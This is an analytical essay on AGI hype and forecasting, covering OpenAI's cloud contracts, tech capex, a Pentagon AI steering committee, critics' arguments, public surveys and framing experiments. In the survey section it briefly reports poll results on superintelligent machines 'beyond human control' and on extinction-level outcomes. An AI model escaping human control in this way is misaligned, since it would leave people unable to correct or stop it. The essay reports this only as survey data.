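The filings that followed confirmed the amounts but not the milestone. According to GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works*, Amazon must pay the $35 billion if OpenAI prepares a public share sale or if another event occurs, which the companies redacted. Altman told CNBC, "We’re not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire takes this as a sign that the event is not AGI. But his answer covers only deals that AGI would stop, so AGI could still be the event that triggers the payment. Amazon's obligation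 expires at the end of 2028.

OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $100 billion of Amazon's cloud services over eight years, having already promised Microsoft an extra $250 billion. These contracts show how expectations create obligations. OpenAI needs to grow rapidly to pay for the computing power, and the cloud companies need it to grow so that they can recover what they spend on data centres. None of them could easily lower their expectations next year.

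When it made the OpenAI deal, Amazon was planning to spend $200 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. By October the plan was about $220 billion, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026). Alphabet planned to spend up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, bringing the total for the four companies to as much as $740 billion.

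These totals don't show how much the companies are spending because they expect AGI. The totals include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and customers already rent much of the computing power for ordinary business. If the equipment lasted five years on average, the four companies would have to earn about $148 billion a year from it to recover what they spent in 2026, before paying for electricity or staff. They could earn that by selling useful products that fell well short of AGI. They could also lose the money even if AGI arrived, for example if a competitor offered it at a much lower price.

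### A Pentagon committee for AGI

In July 2025 a US Senate bill proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" for the Department of Defense (Legiplex, *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604*, 2025). A version of the proposal became law on 18 December as Section 1535 of the annual defence act, with the committee renamed the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

AGI remained part of the committee's job. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*, senior defence officials are to make policy for advanced AI, including systems "approaching artificial general intelligence". They must also assess where the technology is going and what rival countries are doing. The law gave the department until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee and requires a report to Congress by 31 January 2027 (Emerging Technology Observatory, *FY2026 NDAA,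 Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025).

The word "approaching" suggests that AGI will eventually arrive, but the policy does not depend on AGI ever being built. A few meetings a year cost little, and officials who study the question may conclude that AGI is far off. The policy still carries a small risk of the kind van Lente described, because members of a committee created to plan for a technology have a reason to keep treating it as important.

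Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the US government now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. If officials use the new name for a program that merely sorts maintenance records, people can no longer judge from the name how capable a system is. The name may also make an ordinary purchase sound like part of an AI race.

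### Inevitability, conspiracy and illusion

AI Now argues that talk of AGI gives the industry a "veneer of inevitability". If one company does not build it, the reasoning goes, another will, so trying to stop or redirect the work seems pointless. This gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm that existing systems do. AI Now also calls AGI the argument to end all other arguments, because almost any present downside looks small beside a machine that will supposedly solve everything.

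AI Now believes the expectation that AGI is near serves the companies that already control the most data and computing power. As long as AGI seems close, investors have a reason to keep paying for larger models. The expectation also affects which research gets done. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* argues that AGI distracts researchers and policymakers from better-defined goals, and points out that 77% of the experts in the AAAI survey would put systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Investors have largely funded companies that put pursuing AGI first.

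The defence act provides a small test of the claim that AGI distracts governments from present AI systems. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, count nearly two dozen provisions on AI in it. One creates the futures committee, and another requires a standard way to assess the models that the department already uses. The act shows that planning for AGI does not always stop legislators from addressing present systems, but a single law cannot show what they would have done if nobody had talked about AGI.

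Will Douglas Heaven, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, has called AGI the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time. According to the podcast Prime Cyber Insights, he draws parallels between Silicon Valley and fringe movements. The podcast also mentions Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, leading chants of "feel the AGI". Others have compared belief in AGI to religion. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* takes its title from eschatology, the study of the end of the world, and quotes Altman's announcement that "the takeoff has started".

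Heaven's comparison to conspiracy theories fits people who stay confident however often the predicted date moves, but it fits the evidence about AI less well. Conspiracy theorists usually say that someone has hidden the proof, whereas AI companies release models that anyone can try and that outsiders such as METR and ARC Prize test. The companies keep some evidence secret, as Anthropic did when METR assessed its research, but a mathematician can check a proof without trusting the company that produced it. Chanting is not evidence either way, since people can be fervent about something true.

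In *Artificial General Intelligence*, published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Milton Mueller (2025) calls AGI an illusion that distorts digital governance and distracts from it. According to a summary by the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, which Mueller directs, he finds linked fallacies at the heart of the scenarios in which AGI brings disaster. If he is right, governments should not base laws on those scenarios. But the fallacies would not show that AGI itself is an illusion, because someone can reject every story in which AGI destroys humanity and still expect a machine that does most office work.

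### Revenue, progress and warnings

Defenders of the companies can reply that customers pay for what AI does now. People subscribe to ChatGPT for help, and businesses use Microsoft's Copilot, which includes OpenAI's technology, for everyday work. That income would not disappear if everyone stopped believing in AGI.

Despite its revenue, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, The Decoder reported at the time of the $100 billion test. The price of a company also depends on what investors think it will earn later. They valued OpenAI at $300 billion in April 2025 and at $730 billion, excluding new investment, the following February. In October 2025, Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had invested by early 2023. That gain reflects both actual sales and hopes of future earnings, and the valuation does not show how much comes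 from each.

Critics may also underrate real progress. In 2025 AI Now endorsed the view that AI cannot create anything and can only reflect, compress or remix what people have made. That is hard to reconcile with Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, since nobody had a proof to remix. Belsunces Gonçalves wrote in the same year that AGI was not rooted in empirical scientific progress, although METR had already begun to measure how AI systems were improving at long tasks. Such results do not prove that AGI is coming, but critics who leave them out also make claims that go beyond the evidence.

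The effect of warnings about AGI is the hardest to judge. AI Now says that people who fear AGI have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, because a machine powerful enough to end the world also sounds worth owning. Warnings that China could build AGI first can have the same effect. This is plausible, but alarm has slowed other technologies. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, fears about copying people led many countries to ban human reproductive cloning, long before anyone knew how to do it safely.

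A warning can even prevent the event it predicts. Before 2000, experts warned that computers that stored years as two digits might fail at midnight on New Year's Eve. Programmers repaired many of them, and little went wrong. The warning was one reason for the repairs, so the fact that there were so few failures does not show that the warning was hype.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in November 2026 Altman and Brockman asked AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase. If laboratories adopted such limits and kept to them, a warning about superintelligence would have slowed its development. The proposal also publicises OpenAI's belief that superintelligence is within reach, and common limits could help a leading company by holding back its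 rivals.

### Telling hype from a correct forecast

A correct forecast of AGI and an empty promise of it would both attract investors and come from confident people with something to sell. Evidence can help tell them apart only if it is more likely in one case than in the other.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that AGI will arrive by a certain date, and then learns that companies are investing heavily. If this would happen 90% of the time when such a forecast was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong, the odds rise by a factor of 0.9/0.8, and the probability rises only to about 22%. Suppose they instead learn that, in an independent test, an AI system has done an ordinary office job for a year as well as the staff. If that would happen 60% of the time when the forecast was right and 5% when it was wrong, the odds rise twelvefold to 3 to 1, a probability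 of 75%. These percentages are invented, but they show why one good test can be stronger evidence than a trillion dollars of investment.

The most useful tests are outside the seller's control and use tasks its developers have not seen. Hong's comparison of models on Epoch AI's own office work is a modest example. A forecaster's record also helps if they wrote down exact predictions in advance. When a forecaster gives ten separate events an 80% chance, about eight should happen. If only three do, their confidence about AGI deserves little trust.

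A company's concessions in a contract can also suggest what it believes. Under the 2025 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue once the panel verified AGI. Under the 2026 agreement, it pays through 2030 whether or not AGI is verified. A company that was sure of reaching AGI by 2028 would be giving up two years of savings. But OpenAI also gained a cap on the payments and the freedom to sell through other cloud providers, which may have been worth more to it. The change is weak evidence that OpenAI did not expect a panel to verify AGI soon, and it could equally show that both companies were tired of arguing about a definition.

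A prediction of AGI made in 2019 is hard to judge because it may turn out to be right partly by having helped to raise billions of dollars. It would be unfair to call the prediction hype just because AGI could not have been built on 2019 budgets. But the forecaster should have said that it depended on raising more money, and on that money being enough.

Anyone who makes a promise about AGI can say in advance what would count as failure. For Altman's "few thousand days", that would mean choosing a definition of superintelligence and a deadline, such as the end of 2032. If no machine met the definition by then, the forecast would have failed, and a later date would be a new forecast.

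## What the public expects, and whether wording changes it

Critics think that talk of AGI affects the general public as well as investors and lawmakers. O'Sullivan, for instance, argues that people who accept that AGI is coming stop asking whether anyone should build it. If he is right, the public expects AGI partly because of how others talk about it. Polls can show whether people expect AGI, but it takes experiments to show whether the way others talk about it is part of the reason.

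### Whether people think AGI will be built

Two recent surveys produced very different results. In 2024, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza asked a random sample of Swedish adults whether AI would or would not lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans (*When Will AI Transform Society?*, 2025). They received 1,026 responses, and 28.4% of those who answered this question said it would. About 13% expected it within ten years.

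In autumn 2025 a polling firm surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 75% thought someone would develop "expert-level AI" and 15% thought something would prevent it. For "superhuman AI", the figures were 67% and 23%.

The 47-point gap between the US and Swedish surveys may come partly from their wording, so it does not show that Americans are more credulous than Swedes. The US survey defined expert-level AI as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled experts on a wide range of tasks, and most of its examples were desk work, such as drafting contracts. The Swedish question covered every job, including plumbing. AI researchers also gave much later dates when Grace and her colleagues asked about occupations instead of tasks, and Fors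 Connolly and colleagues think their own wording may have made people more sceptical. The surveys also differ in country, year and method, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the question.

Oddly, more Swedish respondents expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines that could do every job (28.4%). At least one in twenty must therefore expect the first without the second. These answers can be consistent, since a machine might outwit people and still be unable to do some manual jobs. But the result suggests that people respond to the picture a question brings to mind rather than work from a single forecast.

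The label may also affect people's forecasts. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports median forecasts among US adults of two years for AGI, five for human-level AI and five for superintelligence. Most definitions treat AGI as at least human-level, so the first two forecasts should be about the same. Respondents may have taken "general" to be a lower standard.

### How the public compares with experts

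The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) allows a fairer comparison, because AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) and members of the public answered the same questions in April and May 2026. Most of the members of the public had taken part in earlier research. One question asked when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

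All three dates now look late. The public's median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, the longest task a model could complete 80% of the time would be three hours long. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR announced a model that exceeded this. By November the 50% horizon had reached 27 hours. If the 80% horizon is about a quarter of that, it is close to seven hours. For software, at least, hype has not made the public expect too much.

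GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a January 2019 report, found that the American public expected such machines sooner than experts did. Americans gave a 50% chance of them by 2026, while experts gave the same chance by 2061. It is now 2026, and AI still cannot do most paid work unaided, though a 50% forecast allows for that. The survey took place years before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field had heard of AGI, so the recent talk of AGI is probably not what made Americans expect human-level machines so soon.

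### Questions that assume an answer

Some polls contain the assumption that critics object to. Bryson Gillette asked "When do you think the following will be developed?", which presupposes that they will be developed. The table compares this wording with two others.

| Survey | How it asks | How a respondent can disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Fors Connolly and colleagues | Asks whether AI will or will not lead to the machines, and asks for a date only if the answer is "will" | By answering "will not" |
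| Forecasting Research Institute | Asks how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then in what year, if it happens | By giving a low probability |
| Bryson Gillette | Asks when | By choosing "Never" from the list of dates |

The US survey let people reject the assumption, but they had to contradict the question's wording to do so. Respondents were also told that many AI researchers expect a rapid transition to superhuman AI "once Expert-level AI exists". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. Only a comparison group asked a neutral question could show whether the wording raised these figures.

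Experts' answers also vary with the wording. Between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart asked the question.

### Whether people want it

Many of the Americans who expect advanced AI do not want it, at least not yet. In the Future of Life Institute poll, 17% said nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and another 40% wanted to wait for proof that it was safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, those two answers totaled 64%. Only 5% wanted either technology developed as quickly as possible.

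Polls in autumn 2026 found similar caution, though they mostly asked about AI in general. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, found that 30% of US adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% agreed with that statement and 8% found the pace too slow. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, describes a survey that asked more directly about future systems, in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

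These results count against the strongest version of O'Sullivan's argument. In the 2025 survey, 75% of adults expected expert-level AI and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 48% (75 + 73 − 100) must have held both views. Expecting AGI evidently does not stop people from wanting a say in it. However, a poll cannot rule out that they would want stricter rules if they heard less about inevitability.

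### Experiments on describing AI's future

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no timeline. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so later differences between the groups probably come from the messages.

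Forecasts with earlier dates did not generally make people more worried about losing jobs, or more willing to support retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were the same. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, perhaps because it seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption.

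The experiment could have missed small effects. With about 610 people in each group, a difference between two percentages near 50% has to be around 5.6 points to be statistically significant. More importantly for the argument about AGI, the three forecasts gave different arrival dates, and no group read that the technology might never come.

Other experiments have varied the tone of the message. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave some Americans a sentence about AI solving the world's problems and others a sentence about AI ending humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one and 58% with neither.

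Longer messages have had larger effects. In a May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 US adults, some participants read a mock news article of roughly 400 words. The article on AI's benefits raised people's ratings of AI's future impact by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, and the article on its risks lowered them by 0.80. The article on risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the article on benefits had no clear effect on that support.

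A definition can also change how people think of AI. In the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 21% of participants said their understanding had changed after reading one, and the two most effective definitions made people focus less on AI as something sentient. The institute also advises communicators to move away from stories of "inevitable harms". The result about definitions doesn't test this advice, since it concerns what people think AI is rather than whether they believe its future is settled.

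So messages about AI can change opinions, especially when they are long and one-sided. But these comparisons vary the date, the tone or the definition, and none of them sets "when AGI arrives" against "if AGI arrives", the difference that matters for the argument about presupposition.

### Presupposed claims in ordinary sentences

Psychologists have tested presuppositions on more everyday subjects. In 1975 Elizabeth Loftus showed 150 students a short film shot from inside a car and then asked them about it. One group answered questions that took for granted things that were not in the film, such as "Did you see a station wagon parked in front of the barn?" Another group answered direct questions about the same things, such as "Did you see a barn?" A third group heard no mention of them. A week later, Loftus asked everyone whether they had seen these things, and on average they wrongly said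 yes this often:

- 29.2% of the time after questions that presupposed them
- 15.6% of the time after direct questions
- 8.4% of the time with no earlier mention

Presupposing the barn therefore had a larger effect than mentioning it in a direct question. But Loftus did not test whether students would have believed a plain statement that there was a barn.

Peter Hornby's 1974 experiment is closer to that comparison. People judged whether sentences matched pictures they saw only briefly. A sentence such as "It is the girl who is riding the bicycle" presupposes that someone is riding a bicycle and asserts that it is the girl. People missed more errors in what such sentences presupposed than in what they asserted. Similarly, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

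These findings make it plausible that readers scrutinize "When AGI arrives, hospitals will change" less than "AGI will arrive", but they do not show how large the effect would be. AGI is controversial, whereas the students had no reason to argue about a barn, and they were remembering a film rather than judging a forecast. On the other hand, they met each false presupposition only once, while someone who follows the news may read "when AGI arrives" every week.

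### The effect of using AI

People may instead expect more from AI because they use it and see what it can do. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University Poll from March 2026, found that Americans were using AI more and that a slight majority thought it was developing faster than they had expected. If hype had raised their expectations too high, more of them would probably complain that progress was slow.

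People who know more about AI also seem more likely to expect expert-level AI, though the evidence isn't very clear. In the 2025 survey by Bryson Gillette, 86% of those who scored highest on a quiz about AI's current abilities expected it, compared with 59% of those who scored lowest. But the correct answer to many of the questions was that AI can already do something, so a person who is easily impressed by AI would tend to score well. Among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, only 71% expected expert-level AI.

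Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, found that concern about AI was also associated with whether people had used a chatbot. This association does not establish that using one changed their minds, since people who already feel strongly about AI may be more or less likely to try one.

Public expectations of AI changed little over a recent nine-month period, despite talk of AGI and rapid progress. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same members of the public and the same experts how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that goes up to 10. The public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25, and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Public expectations may change over years rather than months, or may depend more on films and people's general attitude to technology.

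Commentators often skip these difficulties. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Politico poll as evidence that most Americans are "buying" AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. A poll can show that people share the leaders' fear, but not that the leaders caused it. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This makes it less likely that the leaders simply persuaded people, though people may believe a warning from someone they distrust if it seems to go against that person's interests. O'Sullivan and Salvaggio's work and Barkett's study of company essays also don't test whether talk of AGI affects public belief.

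### An experiment on "when" and "if"

A fairly simple experiment could test the link. Researchers would define AGI for everyone and then randomly assign each person to read one of four versions of a short article about hospitals:

| Version | Key sentence |
|---|---|
| Presupposed | "When companies build AGI, hospitals will need fewer doctors." |
| Asserted | "Companies will build AGI. Hospitals will then need fewer doctors." |
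| Open | "If companies build AGI, hospitals will need fewer doctors." |
| Control | No mention of AGI |

Afterwards, everyone would write down any doubts about the article, say whether they thought AGI would exist by 2040, and rate their support for regulating it. The researchers would repeat the last two questions a week later, as Loftus did with the barn.

If "when" makes people take AGI for granted, more people should expect AGI after reading the presupposed version than after reading the open one. If it also makes them scrutinize the claim less, they should raise fewer doubts about AGI's arrival than people who read the plain assertion. If the presupposed and open versions produced the same answers, the critics' complaint would be about logic, not public opinion.

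The researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group, or some 6,200 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who expect AGI. Even with that many people, a null result would be more convincing if participants had read several such articles over a few weeks, because one article is much less exposure than years of headlines.
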